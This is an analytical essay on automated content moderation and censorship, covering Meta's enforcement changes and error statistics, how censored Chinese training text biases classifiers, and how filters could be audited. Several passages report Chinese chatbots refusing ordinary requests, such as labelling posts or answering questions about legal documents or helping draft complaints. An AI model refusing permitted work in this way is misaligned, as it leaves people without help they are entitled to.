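In January 2025, Meta announced that it would allow more speech on Facebook and Instagram. Its software had been scanning for every kind of violation, but would now focus on illegal and high-severity content, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. For less severe violations, Meta would rely more on users to report a post before it acted. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, who blamed automated scanning for "too many mistakes and too much content being censored".

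Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in every ten of the millions of items the company removed each day in December 2024 may have been removed by mistake, not counting action against large spam attacks. To reduce the errors, Meta switched off the automated systems that made the most mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. Raising a threshold changes which posts get removed even if the written policy stays the same.

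Removals then fell sharply, according to EMARKETER's figures for the two platforms together.

| Type of content | Items acted on, January–March 2024 | Items acted on, January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct | 7.4 million | 3.4 million |
| Bullying and harassment | 7.9 million | 5.1 million |
| Spam | 436 million | 366 million |

Meta reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%. But the number of mistakes also falls when a platform removes less. If 15% of hateful conduct removals had been wrong in both years, wrongful removals would have dropped from 1.11 million to 0.51 million without the filter getting any better at recognising hate speech.

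Precision avoids this problem because it is the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first worldwide figures, more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026. The December 2024 estimate implies a precision of 80% to 90%, so if it also covered the whole world, precision has improved by 1 to 12 percentage points. Meta reported higher figures to the EU for the second half of 2025 (96% for Facebook and 97% for Instagram), but those cover only its automated moderation.

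Even at these levels, there are many mistakes. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Meta emphasizes that these were less than 0.1% of everything people posted, which is also true, because people posted hundreds of billions of items.

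The new approach probably also left up many posts that Meta would once have correctly removed. Removals for hateful conduct fell by 4 million. Even if a fifth of the 7.4 million removals in early 2024 had been mistakes, eliminating all of them would explain only about 1.5 million of the fall. The other 2.5 million would be correct removals that Meta no longer made, unless people posted less hate speech or the policy had narrowed. EFF, which has criticised Meta's moderation for more than a decade, welcomed the attempt to reduce mistakes in theory but doubted that Meta would do so carefully.

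### What happened to harmful content

Meta measures the impact of missed violations by their prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Reviewers label a sample of viewed content to produce the estimate. In each report since January 2025, Meta has described prevalence as stable in most areas, with a few exceptions that always include violent and graphic content on Facebook.

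| Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January–March 2025 | about 0.09% | more sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| April–June 2025 | increased | the effort to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | largely better training and workflows for reviewers |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | adjustments to detection software |
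| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | real-world events |

Prevalence roughly tripled in 18 months, which is easy to miss when each report compares one period with the one before. Meta attributed only the first two increases to its rule change. The explanation given for the third is that newly trained reviewers labelled the samples differently. If so, the earlier figures may have been too low. Readers cannot tell from the published numbers how much of the increase came from looser filtering.

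Software bugs can also look like policy changes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025. Earlier that year, another bug had reduced removals of organised hate on Facebook.

Sometimes Meta rewrites the policy itself. In March 2026 it announced that it would remove content about QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, or Antifa, a loose left-wing movement, if the post also contained signs of a threat. Meta can also keep enforcing a policy after repealing it. In late 2025 it was reviewing accounts it had banned, partly to make sure that it was not still enforcing repealed policies.

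Governments' demands can also change the amount of filtering, and outsiders may not learn why. Indonesia requires Meta to block gambling content automatically. Meta's worldwide restrictions under local law fell from 148 million items in the first half of 2024 to just over 27 million in the second half of 2025, mostly because it blocked less in Indonesia. Meta does not explain in its reports whether Indonesian officials asked for less, gamblers posted less, or it adjusted its filter.

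In China the rules can tighten and loosen within weeks. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, calls this "threshold whiplash". Officials tighten controls around sensitive moments, and if the public reacts badly, Beijing issues new guidance and abruptly relaxes the controls. A classifier trained on deletions from the strict period would keep applying the old rules until someone retrained it.

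### Two encyclopaedias, two sets of associations

A filter's values can also change without any new rule when the text it learns from changes. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) shows how censorship affects software through its training text.

They studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers (here 300) calculated from the words that tend to appear near it. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Developers often calculated embeddings once, from a very large body of text, and reused them in many programs.

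One set of embeddings came from Chinese Wikipedia and the other from Baidu Baike, an encyclopaedia run by the Chinese search company Baidu. Baike's editors must register their real names, reviewers check every edit before publication, and on sensitive subjects editors may cite only government media. When Yang and Roberts tried to create a page on the "June Fourth Movement", the site returned an error. The 2015 block on Chinese Wikipedia reduced its readership, and an earlier block had also led people outside China to contribute less. By 2019 Baike was 16 times larger than Chinese Wikipedia, which made it more attractive to developers.

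To compare the two, Yang and Roberts measured whether a word such as "democracy" lay closer to positive words or to negative ones. For a word t, a set of positive words A and a set of negative words B, the score is

s(t) = average of cos(t, a) over A − average of cos(t, b) over B,

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two words' lists of numbers, which is higher when the lists are more alike. They averaged the score over a group of related words, subtracted the Wikipedia average from the Baike average, and divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 a large one. A negative number means that Baike was less favourable.

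They used two lists of comparison words. The first reflected themes in Chinese propaganda, with synonyms of stability and prosperity as positive words and synonyms of chaos and decline as negative ones. The second was a general dictionary of positive and negative words.

| Concept | Compared with propaganda words | Compared with general words |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
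| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |

Baike linked freedom and collective action more closely to chaos and decline, but not to bad things in general. Democracy scored lower on both lists.

The researchers expected Baike to portray dissidents negatively, but censorship had left it with little text about them, which is probably why the results were inconsistent. Chinese Wikipedia was a sixteenth of Baike's size, but it had more pages linking to two-thirds of the 18 people tested.

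Yang and Roberts then tested whether the associations affected a practical task. They trained classifiers to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same human-labelled examples and changing only the embeddings. In the best type of classifier, the Baike version was right on 82.8% of test headlines and the Wikipedia version on 81.6%, but they made different mistakes. The Baike versions rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively, and those about people the party praises more positively. In one type of classifier, the Baike version gave a negative label to a headline in which Taiwan's president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. The Wikipedia version and the human labellers called it positive.

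The study cannot separate censorship from other differences between the two sites, such as who chooses to edit them. It also tested sentiment, not whether a post should be removed. But it shows that a standard accuracy test can miss a political difference between two classifiers. Yang and Roberts saw no obvious way to correct for the difference, because an unbiased attitude towards democracy is hard to define.

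### Yang's experiment on the censors' own data

Yang later argued that repression also damages the filters that enforce it. People who fear punishment avoid forbidden subjects or write about them in coded language, and censors delete much of what remains, so a filter has few examples of the speech it is supposed to catch. He called this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in a 2023 abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), and later called it the authoritarian data problem.

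*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes Yang's experiment. Yang scored 10 million Weibo posts with a real political sensitivity model from an unnamed Chinese social media company, which let him approximate the methods that Chinese censors use. He then examined how the accuracy of automated censorship varied with the amount of earlier censorship and repression.

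Accuracy fell as repression rose. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports in the abstract of its later version that this happened especially during political crises. The 2023 abstract describes these as times when people reveal what they really think. Training on more of the same kind of data barely improved accuracy, but adding posts by Chinese-speaking Twitter users on similar subjects improved it significantly. The abstracts and Farrell's account give the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is unclear whether a censor would miss a few posts in a thousand or a large share of them.

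An invented example shows why a filter could perform so much worse in a crisis. Suppose 50,000 posts in the training data mention blank paper and censors removed five of them, or one in 10,000, so the filter learns that the phrase is harmless. Then demonstrators hold up blank sheets, as they did across China in November 2022, and 6,000 of the next 10,000 posts that mention blank paper are about the protest. A filter that relied on the old ratio would let nearly all the protest posts through.

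More data might not help in this example. Ten times as many posts from the same quiet period would contain about 500,000 mentions and 50 removals, the same ratio, so the filter would give the same wrong answer with higher confidence. Posts from a place where people had openly discussed protesting with blank paper would change the ratio.

Foreign posts also have limits as training data. Law argues that political talk on Western platforms differs from the coded language of Weibo and WeChat, and that foreign workers hired to write or label examples would struggle to understand the slang. He takes academic simulations to show that imported data do not make up for the censored data. This is compatible with Farrell's account, since foreign data can improve a filter significantly and still leave it well short of what it would achieve with uncensored data. Law advises Chinese citizens on Western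 platforms to write plainly so that censors cannot collect new examples of coded speech there.

Law's advice follows from a point in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023). Censored text affects AI that companies build in democracies, and text from democracies gives authoritarian governments information they have suppressed at home.

The evidence from outside Yang's experiment is only suggestive. Cao and colleagues found the gap between a commercial filter and human censors that his argument would predict, but frequent changes in censors' orders would also produce one. A filter's weakness in a crisis may also be short-lived. Once human reviewers begin deleting posts about blank paper, those deletions become new training examples, and a company could retrain the filter within days. The danger to a government would be greatest in the first hours, when the fewest people have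 understood the code.

### Whether language models escape the problem

Yang tested a company's sensitivity model rather than a language model trained on much of the web. A modern language model's training data probably includes Chinese-language accounts of the Tiananmen massacre, and an operator can explain a new slogan in the prompt without collecting thousands of examples. Both would reduce the shortage he described.

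The labelling test in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* supports the same conclusion, since three of the Chinese models could correctly label even requests they had refused to help with. But the test used requests in plain language and did not include new slang or a sudden crisis.

Doubao often declined even to label requests about organising in China, which illustrates a different weakness. Roberts told Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that a government that censors an AI model and then uses it to find sensitive posts may get a worse censor. She had found that DeepSeek refused some questions about Chinese legal documents and got others wrong. A company could avoid the problem by using an uncensored version internally, but its engineers would then need permission to keep a model that produces forbidden content.

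Access to the whole web does not make a model politically neutral either. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* reports that, in the public web dataset CulturaX, Chinese text that shares long passages with state media is 16 times as common as text from Baidu. Excluding Baidu's encyclopaedia would therefore remove only a small part of the official text.

The mix of Chinese text available for training may also be shifting. Yang (2024) reports in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that Baidu Baike has over 27 million entries and Chinese Wikipedia has 1.3 million, a ratio of about 21 to 1. In 2019 the ratio was 16 to 1. More than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, so most new Chinese text comes from people who write under its rules. A developer who retrained the same model each year on new web text could slightly change its political outlook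 without intending to.

Yang's finding concerns a model's ability to recognise what a censor wants removed, while the evidence about state media concerns whether the model has absorbed the state's view of which ideas are dangerous. A model can learn to recognise this material from foreign text and still absorb the state's view. Modern models seem to have partly overcome the difficulty with recognition, but they still absorb that view.

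### When a company replaces the model

A platform can quickly change the software that applies its rules, as Meta has done. In early 2025 Meta was testing language models it had trained on its policies, and had begun using them to take posts out of human reviewers' queues when the model was highly confident that a post broke no rule. By late 2025 a new model had outperformed both Meta's existing software and its reviewers at detecting fake celebrity accounts, and Meta planned to move to such models over the next few years. By June 2026 AI did half of Meta's content review. Meta credits language models with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026.

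Average scores do not show how many individual decisions change when one model replaces another. In a hypothetical example, 100,000 posts on a platform break a rule, and an old and a new filter both have 90% precision and 90% recall. Each filter removes 90,000 of those posts and 10,000 that do not break the rule. The table shows how many decisions change if the filters' errors are independent.

| Posts | Removed by both filters | Removed only by the old one | Removed only by the new one |
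|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 81,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Innocent | almost none | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |

If the two filters made errors independently, about 19,000 of the old filter's 100,000 removals would stay up under the new one, and the new one would remove about 19,000 other posts. The published precision and recall would not change. In reality, the filters would share some errors, so fewer decisions would change. Depending on the overlap, anywhere from none to 20,000 of the old removals could stay up with the same scores.

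Yang and Roberts's test on headlines is a small, real example of this. They replaced one component, kept the rules and the labelled examples, and got nearly the same accuracy, but the errors leaned in a different political direction. Chatbots from one developer can also treat political material very differently, as Google's two Gemini 3 models and Alibaba's successive Qwen models did. The two AI judges in the Qwen study disagreed too, and switching from one to the other could have halved a company's estimate of how much more often Chinese models slant their answers than foreign models do. These results measure refusals and slant, though, and a moderation model with a detailed written policy might be more consistent.

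A change may also affect some languages differently from others. Suppose that a replacement raises precision from 90% to 92% for 98% of removals, but lowers it from 90% to 60% for the other 2%, which are in a minority language. Overall precision rises to about 91.4%, and the company can truthfully announce an improvement, but the share of removals that are wrongful in the minority language rises from 10% to 40%. Meta's employees have complained that its AI systems miss nuance outside English, and a single worldwide precision figure cannot show whether they are right.

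### When the measuring instrument changes too

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would also use AI to measure the prevalence of harmful content, and that its next reports would reflect this. A new measuring tool can create an apparent trend by itself. If b is the true share of views that go to forbidden content, r the share of it that the tool recognises and f the share of innocent content that it labels as forbidden, then

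measured prevalence = r·b + f·(1 − b).

With b at 0.1% and r at 90%, a tool that wrongly labels one in 10,000 innocent items gives a measured prevalence of 0.10%. A tool that wrongly labels five in 10,000 gives 0.14%. Switching from the first tool to the second would raise the reported prevalence by 40% with no change in the content. Meta reported increases of about that size for nudity on Instagram in late 2025 and attributed them to new training for reviewers.

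Using similar models for enforcement and measurement creates a more serious problem. If both mistake a new kind of abuse for a harmless joke, the post stays up and is counted as allowed. The reported fall in nudity on Facebook came in the first report after Meta's announcement about measurement. The fall may be entirely real, but an outsider would want to know whether people or AI labelled the samples in each period.

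### Who could notice

Changes to a written policy are the easiest drift to detect, because anyone who keeps copies can compare them. Ordinary users may still miss them. Meta offers a short course to people who break a rule, and nearly half of those who answered a question about it said they hadn't known the rule. Changes to thresholds are harder to track, because Meta reports that it raised them but not by how much. Outsiders can only infer the size of the change from removal counts, which Meta has published every six months instead of every three since the start of 2026.

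Outsiders find changes in Chinese censors' unpublished rules mainly by repeating the same tests, as researchers did with the firewall. Companies that receive the censors' orders know more but have good reasons to keep quiet.

Outsiders can see little of the drift in training data, because commercial developers do not disclose the data. A developer could keep dated copies of its training text and track how the mix of sources changes. The obvious way for a censor to check a filter is to test it on recent posts that people have already labelled, but those posts come from the same self-censoring public as the training data, so the filter would score well until a crisis. Tests with invented slogans might expose the weakness earlier, if the censor's staff could guess how people would protest.

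Before replacing a model, a company can measure the change by running the old and new versions on the same posts. It could then publish the share of decisions that differ, by policy and language, without releasing any posts. People could recheck a sample of the disagreements to find out which version applied the rule better. They would need the policy in force at the time, because otherwise a model that follows an updated rule would appear to make mistakes.

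Outsiders can do something similar with a fixed set of test posts if they know which model they are testing. They can download and keep each version of an open model, but an online service can change its model without notice. The EU's database records whether software made a decision, but not which version. If a platform's removals of Slovak posts suddenly doubled, the database would not show whether the cause was a new model, a lower threshold or a change in what people were posting.

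## Whether automation makes political control easier

A company that sets a filter's threshold weighs the trouble it expects from missing a forbidden post against the trouble it expects from removing a permitted one. A government that can increase the trouble companies expect from missed posts can make filters stricter across a whole industry without ordering a single removal.

### Why a company that fears misses removes too much

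Suppose a filter estimates that a post has a probability p of being forbidden. Let L be the penalty for leaving up a forbidden post and c the cost to the company of removing an innocent one. Leaving the post up costs the company pL on average, and removing it costs (1 − p)c. The company does better to remove the post when

pL > (1 − p)c, or p > c / (L + c).

| Penalty for a miss, compared with the cost of a wrongful removal | Company removes a post when its chance of being forbidden exceeds | Innocent share of posts right at that threshold |
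|---|---|---|
| equal | 50% | 50% |
| 9 times | 10% | 90% |
| 99 times | 1% | 99% |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 99.9% |

In the last row, the threshold is one in 1,000, which is also the share of posts that break a rule on the hypothetical platform from earlier examples. If the penalty rose any further, the company would do best to remove even a post it knew nothing about, which in practice would mean closing the comments or refusing the whole subject.

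More accurate software reduces the damage even if the threshold stays the same, because it scores most posts close to 0% or 100%. But no software can do this under a rule as vague as China's ban on harming the nation's image.

Legal scholars call the result collateral censorship. Felix Wu defines it in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* (2011) as a private company suppressing other people's speech to avoid liability for that speech. Fear of liability also makes writers censor themselves, so Wu asks why companies would suppress more than the writers would. One reason is that a writer can gain things from a post that the company does not, such as a reputation, revenge on a bad employer or the satisfaction of warning others. A website earns advertising money from posts in general and loses almost nothing by deleting one. In the formula, c is much larger for the writer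 than for the company. The company also knows less about whether an allegation is true and has less time to find out.

Wu expects true whistleblowing to suffer most, because it is both valuable to the public and risky to host. If 100 people accuse their employers of wrongdoing, and each accusation has a 10% chance of being unlawful, a company in the third row of the table would delete all 100, although about 90 are lawful.

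One way to discourage companies from deleting too much is to hold them liable only after somebody complains. Wu objects that a company may then delete whatever people complain about, and cites a study in which more than 30% of copyright complaints raised substantive legal questions. American law goes further and protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, which brings their liability close to zero. Some scholars think this protection is unnecessary because customers would leave a company that deleted too much. Wu doubts that this pressure is strong enough, since users often have little choice of platform and cannot easily see what a company blocks.

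Governments can also make political control easier by getting internet companies to help. Balkin (2014), in *Old School/New School Speech Regulation*, describes states that threaten these companies with liability, offer them immunity in return for cooperation, or let them know what officials would like. Companies often want to avoid legal uncertainty, so they may help without any threat. The 2016 agreement on hate speech between four American companies and the European Commission could be an example.

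Chinese companies face heavy penalties for leaving up banned content, but removing too much also hurts them. *The business of censorship* (2016), a Committee to Protect Journalists report on leaked Weibo documents, describes a company trying to satisfy government censors while encouraging users to keep posting. A site that deleted every doubtful post would lose its users. A chatbot company risks less by refusing, because a user who gets no answer to one political question can still use the chatbot for everything else. This may be why Chinese chatbots refuse to help with criticism that human censors once left up on social media.

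The formula explains the direction of these errors better than their size. Under the same law, Baidu-Chat blocked 13 times as many test questions as Doubao in March 2025. The two companies may have expected different penalties, or they may just have had different software. Job advertisements show no clear rise in censor hiring after Chinese regulators punished companies. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because a company can lower its blocking threshold in minutes without hiring anyone.

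Researchers could test the theory properly if a regulator suddenly fined one platform heavily and nothing else changed. They could copy borderline posts there and on similar platforms before censors acted, as King and colleagues did, and compare how many disappeared before and after the fine. If deletions of borderline posts did not rise more on the fined platform than on the others, something other than its own fear of liability would have to explain the excess deletions.

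### Cheaper and earlier, with fewer witnesses

Governments could get companies to enforce censorship before good software existed, so the case that automation strengthens rulers depends on what the software adds. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, argue that replacing manual censors with machine learning makes censorship cheaper and harder to notice or evade. Rulers benefit when censorship is hard to notice because obvious repression can backfire. After Saudi Arabia arrested well-known online activists, Google searches for their names increased. When China blocked Instagram during the 2014 Hong Kong protests, some users began using software to bypass the firewall and then found other forbidden material with it.

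Software can also act before anybody reads a post. Balkin compares such techniques to prior restraint, the legal term for stopping speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Law gives an example from September 2025, when a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. A WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality. The message stayed on the sender's computer, vanished from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague. Human reviewers could not have read every private message that week in time to block the joke.

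Law says it is unclear whether AI has significantly reduced what China spends on "stability maintenance", its term for public security. A Taiwanese defence institute estimated this spending at 1,331.7 billion yuan for 2019, more than the official military budget of 1,189.9 billion. But the figure covers far more than censorship, so even large savings on content reviewers might not show up in it.

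Replacing reviewers also removes people who might refuse to do the work. Liu Lipeng began training as a censor at Weibo in 2011. The job paid 2,000 yuan a month for day shifts of 11 hours and night shifts of 13, according to Made in China Journal's *Me and My Censor* (2025). For four months in 2013 he deleted almost nothing. He let three or four thousand posts build up and then released them all at once, which censors called a "total pass in one click", according to an excerpt from the same article in Melbourne Asia Review.

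He also kept Weibo's internal logs, which he gave to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) before leaving China, according to Radio Free Asia's interview with him, *Former Chinese Censor Calls on Social Media Users to Stand Up*. The logs run to several hundred pages and contain most of the orders given to Weibo's censorship departments between April 2011 and late 2014, according to China Digital Times' *Documents Show How Weibo Filters Sensitive News*. They continue past his departure in 2013, so he probably had help getting the last part. CPJ's interview with its source, *Read and delete*, includes a note that the committee could not verify the former employee's account.

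Other censors have spoken out in smaller ways. Reason (2013) reported that when officials rewrote the newspaper Southern Weekly's new year editorial in January 2013, a public complaint about pressure from both officials and users appeared on a Weibo manager's account. Global Voices' *Confessions from a Chinese censorship worker* (2023) published part of an interview with a woman calling herself Blowfish Princess, who had reviewed posts for a major platform. Courthouse News reports that a former censor named Zeng described how censors removed Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang's warning about Covid-19.

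These few people came from an industry that placed at least 560,000 job advertisements in eight years, and most reviewers presumably did what their employers asked. Software also limited how much a reluctant censor could do. *A Day in the Life of an Internet Censor* (Yi-Ling Liu, 2026) reports that Weibo's system blocked the most sensitive phrases automatically and left people to judge the milder ones. Liu Lipeng could therefore release only posts that the software had not blocked. Weibo also found and deleted some posts after publication, so some of those he released were probably deleted later.

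Using fewer reviewers does not necessarily reduce leaks. The 600 gigabytes of leaked Geedge files included source code, and the dataset linked to Baidu was on an unsecured server. A filter needs written instructions, training data and test results, and anyone who copies them learns more than one censor could describe from memory. Automation removes most of the people who could hesitate over a particular post, but it leaves engineers who know how the whole system works.

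A company could measure whether its reviewers restrained the system by having a second team recheck the flagged political posts that reviewers released. The second team would apply the orders in force on the day of each decision, without knowing what that decision was. If reviewers had released many posts that the orders clearly forbade, and few of them by mistake, they were softening the rules, and automation would end that. If they had wrongly removed posts as often as they wrongly released them, they were only a slower and more expensive filter.

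### What a ruler no longer hears

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has argued that dictatorships' wish to collect all information in one place used to be a weakness, but that machine learning could turn it into an advantage. Karpa and colleagues describe one way this might happen. Surveillance produces data that improve AI, and better AI makes surveillance more effective, so a state that watches its people closely may get further and further ahead.

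Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that AI can mislead authoritarian governments about their own policies. Officials report good figures because their careers depend on them. The output of a model trained on those figures indicates that the policies are working, so the leadership continues them, and officials then have even more reason to report success. Democracies have this problem too, but they also have newspapers, courts and opposition parties that point out mistakes. The article, as quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*, warns that AI can reinforce authoritarian regimes' "own ideologies and fantasies". Farrell later called the article's arguments "plausibility claims" and regarded Yang's finding, that repression makes automated censorship less accurate, as the first serious evidence for something similar.

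A filter can start such a loop even if nobody falsifies a figure. In a hypothetical example, people in a province write 10,000 posts a month complaining about a bank, and the filter deletes half of them. A fifth of the people whose posts disappear stop complaining. Officials track the number of complaints that remain online.

| | Complaints written | Complaints still online | People who are angry |
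|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| A year later | 2,824 | 1,412 | 10,000 |

The official's chart shows complaints about the bank falling by 72%, although nobody's opinion of the bank has changed. If the official takes this as proof that the policy works, they will not look for a better one.

A censor can count the posts it deletes, and companies evidently do pass on some of what they find, since Blowfish Princess's job included compiling reports on online opinion as well as reviewing posts. But counting deleted posts would not help the official in the example, because the damage comes from people giving up on complaining, and the number of complaints written also fell by 72%.

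A filter that people do not notice would deprive a ruler of less information about what they think. Weibo has hidden some posts from everyone except the users who wrote them, who might keep complaining while the company recorded every word. Chatbot companies can also collect this information, since a user has to type a question before the chatbot can refuse it. This weakens the claim that censorship necessarily keeps the censor uninformed, though users who get no replies for long enough will probably suspect that their posts are hidden.

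Someone also has to pass the information upwards honestly. Farrell describes how rulers try to get round this problem by running opinion polls that only officials may read, or by setting up petition systems. Karpa and colleagues argue that if the central government of a large authoritarian state allows no independent sources, it depends entirely on regional officials and the security services, who can exploit that dependence. In a formal model in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, repression makes losing power worse for a dictator, who then values loyalty over competence when choosing subordinates, and bad decisions become more likely.

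The Li Wenliang case shows how much harm deleting a post can do, since he was trying to warn others about a deadly disease while officials could still have acted. But people decided to suppress early reports of the disease, and a more accurate filter would have carried out their decision faster, so the case is not evidence against automation in particular.

Blunt filters probably discard the criticism of officials that human censors left up so the government could learn from it. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* argues that chatbot companies can copy the list of sensitive subjects but not the monitoring and responses to complaints that once made the censorship selective. Refusals also affect ordinary tasks, such as drafting or translating a letter, that social media moderators never touched. A citizen who cannot get help writing a complaint to the city government may not send one. But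 people complained to Chinese officials long before chatbots existed, and they can still write a letter that a chatbot refuses to draft.

Law expects the weakness to matter most during unrest, when new slogans get past the software and there might be too few human moderators to cope, particularly if a slowing economy had forced cuts. He points to the government's slow reaction to the blank-paper protests. Censors were also late to react to the immortality joke, though not by long, and suppressed discussion of the subject after it had risen sharply on Chinese platforms. They didn't need to train a filter on the joke, since adding a few words to a list would have been enough. Blank paper was harder to censor because it had no words to list.

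A commenter on Farrell's post raised the more basic objection that the Chinese government has lasted since 1949 with poor information and may not need good data about public opinion to survive. Local informants and a loyal army may matter much more. The objection is fair, but a government can survive and still make serious mistakes that better information would have prevented.

The government could test the claim that automation makes rulers more ignorant by comparing its private polls with the complaint counts its software produces. If the two diverged more in provinces that filtered more heavily, that would support the claim. Outsiders cannot see the polls, but they can time how long each new protest slogan survives on Chinese platforms. If survival times kept shrinking as companies adopted newer models, even for slogans without obvious keywords, Law's optimism would look misplaced. Outsiders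 could also repeat King and colleagues' experiment with planted posts to see how much criticism of officials still stays up.

### Whether anyone can audit a filter

Automation might still make power over speech easier to supervise, because software keeps records and people can test it. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) argues that lawmakers have wrongly treated moderation as a series of court cases in which each user deserves reasons and an appeal. On a large platform, she argues, this produces "accountability theatre". She wants regulators to examine the design of the whole system instead, including decisions that companies make long before anyone writes a given post.

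Speaking to Hendrix (2022) on *The Sunday Show*, a Tech Policy Press podcast, Douek explained the problem with appeals. Meta's Oversight Board had reported 20 times as many appeals from people whose own posts Facebook had removed as from people who wanted someone else's post removed. She saw no reason to think that Facebook wrongly removed posts 20 times as often as it wrongly left them up. People care more about their own posts, so a system that relies on appeals mostly corrects wrongful removals and neglects posts that should have been removed.

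She also argued that a company moderating millions of posts has to choose which mistakes it prefers. Early in the pandemic, Facebook banned advertisements for masks and mistakenly removed posts by volunteers who were making them. A looser rule would have let through more sellers of counterfeit masks. Her earlier *Governing Online Speech* says that regulators should therefore ask what error rates are reasonable, which amounts to choosing the ratio of L to c openly.

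An audit of this kind has to measure how many prohibited posts the filter misses, which is hard because such misses are rare. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) shows that stratified sampling can produce estimates of recall (the share of prohibited posts a filter catches) that are right on average. The auditor divides posts into groups, samples some groups more heavily than others, and corrects for this in the calculation.

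On the invented platform with 100 million posts a day, the filter misses 5,000 forbidden posts among the roughly 98.9 million that stay up. An auditor who read 10,000 of these at random would find an average of 0.5 misses. Suppose that one million of the posts scored just below the threshold and that this group contains 4,500 of the misses. A random sample of 10,000 from the group should turn up about 45, and the auditor would estimate that the group contains roughly 3,200 to 5,800. That estimate is precise enough to be useful, and a small team could read the sample.

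The other 500 misses are spread among almost 98 million low-scoring posts. On about 95 days in 100, a sample of 10,000 of these posts would contain no misses, and the auditor would estimate recall at about 95.5%. On most of the other days, the sample would contain one miss, which would represent about 9,800 and cut the estimate to about 87%. The estimates average out to the true figure of 95%, but a single audit could mislead. Low-scoring misses are also the ones the software does not recognize as forbidden, such as posts with a new slur or slogan, so this method is weakest where a filter is most likely to fail.

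Wrongful removals are easier to audit than posts wrongly left up, since the removed posts are in one place and many of them may be mistakes. Auditors can also run the same post through the software again with a different name or dialect, a test they cannot repeat under the same conditions with a human reviewer. Where a company won't cooperate, the number of removals it reversed still gives a minimum for its wrongful removals.

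Other researchers doubt that better statistics would make companies accountable. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held workshops with 33 people who work on moderation in companies and civil society. They broadly agreed on what good moderation looks like, including transparency and accountability. Blackwell blames the failure to achieve it partly on exploitative labour practices, too little investment in safety and the pressure of operating worldwide. An audit would document these problems without giving the company a reason to spend more.

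Secrecy is a separate obstacle. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six government AI systems, including American licence-plate readers, British facial-recognition vans and a Chinese police platform. Systems directly controlled by security agencies often escaped formal review. Where many organisations shared a system, responsibility was spread so widely that nobody was held accountable. Safeguards that relied on human oversight failed when the people using the system did not follow them. None of the six is a content filter, and the study relies on public documents in English. But responsibility is divided in the same way when a state delegates censorship to companies, because the state can say that the company chose what to delete and the company can say that it was obeying the law.

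Kate Klonick, a law professor who studies platforms, replied to Douek in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*. She agrees that moderation is a system and that appeals alone cannot fix it, but she expects Douek's remedies, such as annual plans, compliance reports and audits, to produce theatre of their own. She cites research on factories where workers who were watched more closely got better at hiding what they did. She is more worried about who would do the auditing. Douek proposes a government agency that would set more specific standards over time, and Klonick thinks it is dangerous to give a state undefined power over the "quality" of speech, especially over automated filtering that the public cannot see.

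The European records partly support both arguments, since mandatory reporting exposed X's contradictory accounts of its own automation but did not make X correct them. A fairer test would be for vetted researchers to use their DSA access to internal data to recheck a platform's published precision and recall. If the figures matched, or if the platform corrected its filter after a mismatch, statistical oversight would have worked. If the platform supplied unusable data, or ignored a bad result without penalty, the sceptics would be right about that platform at least.

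### What else the logs can do

Klonick's worry about the state is easier to judge with a list of what an auditor would need from a company.

| Record | How an auditor could use it | How a censor could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Text and score of each post | estimate misses and wrongful removals | find what gets past the filter and block it |
| Author of each post | check whether some groups lose more innocent posts | list the people who often write near the line |
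| Each reviewer's decisions | find rules that reviewers misread | find reviewers who release too much |
| Rule in force on each date | separate mistakes from changes of policy | check that the company obeyed an order |

The third row describes how a company could have used its logs to catch Liu Lipeng. After he leaked them, the same logs let outsiders study what officials had ordered.

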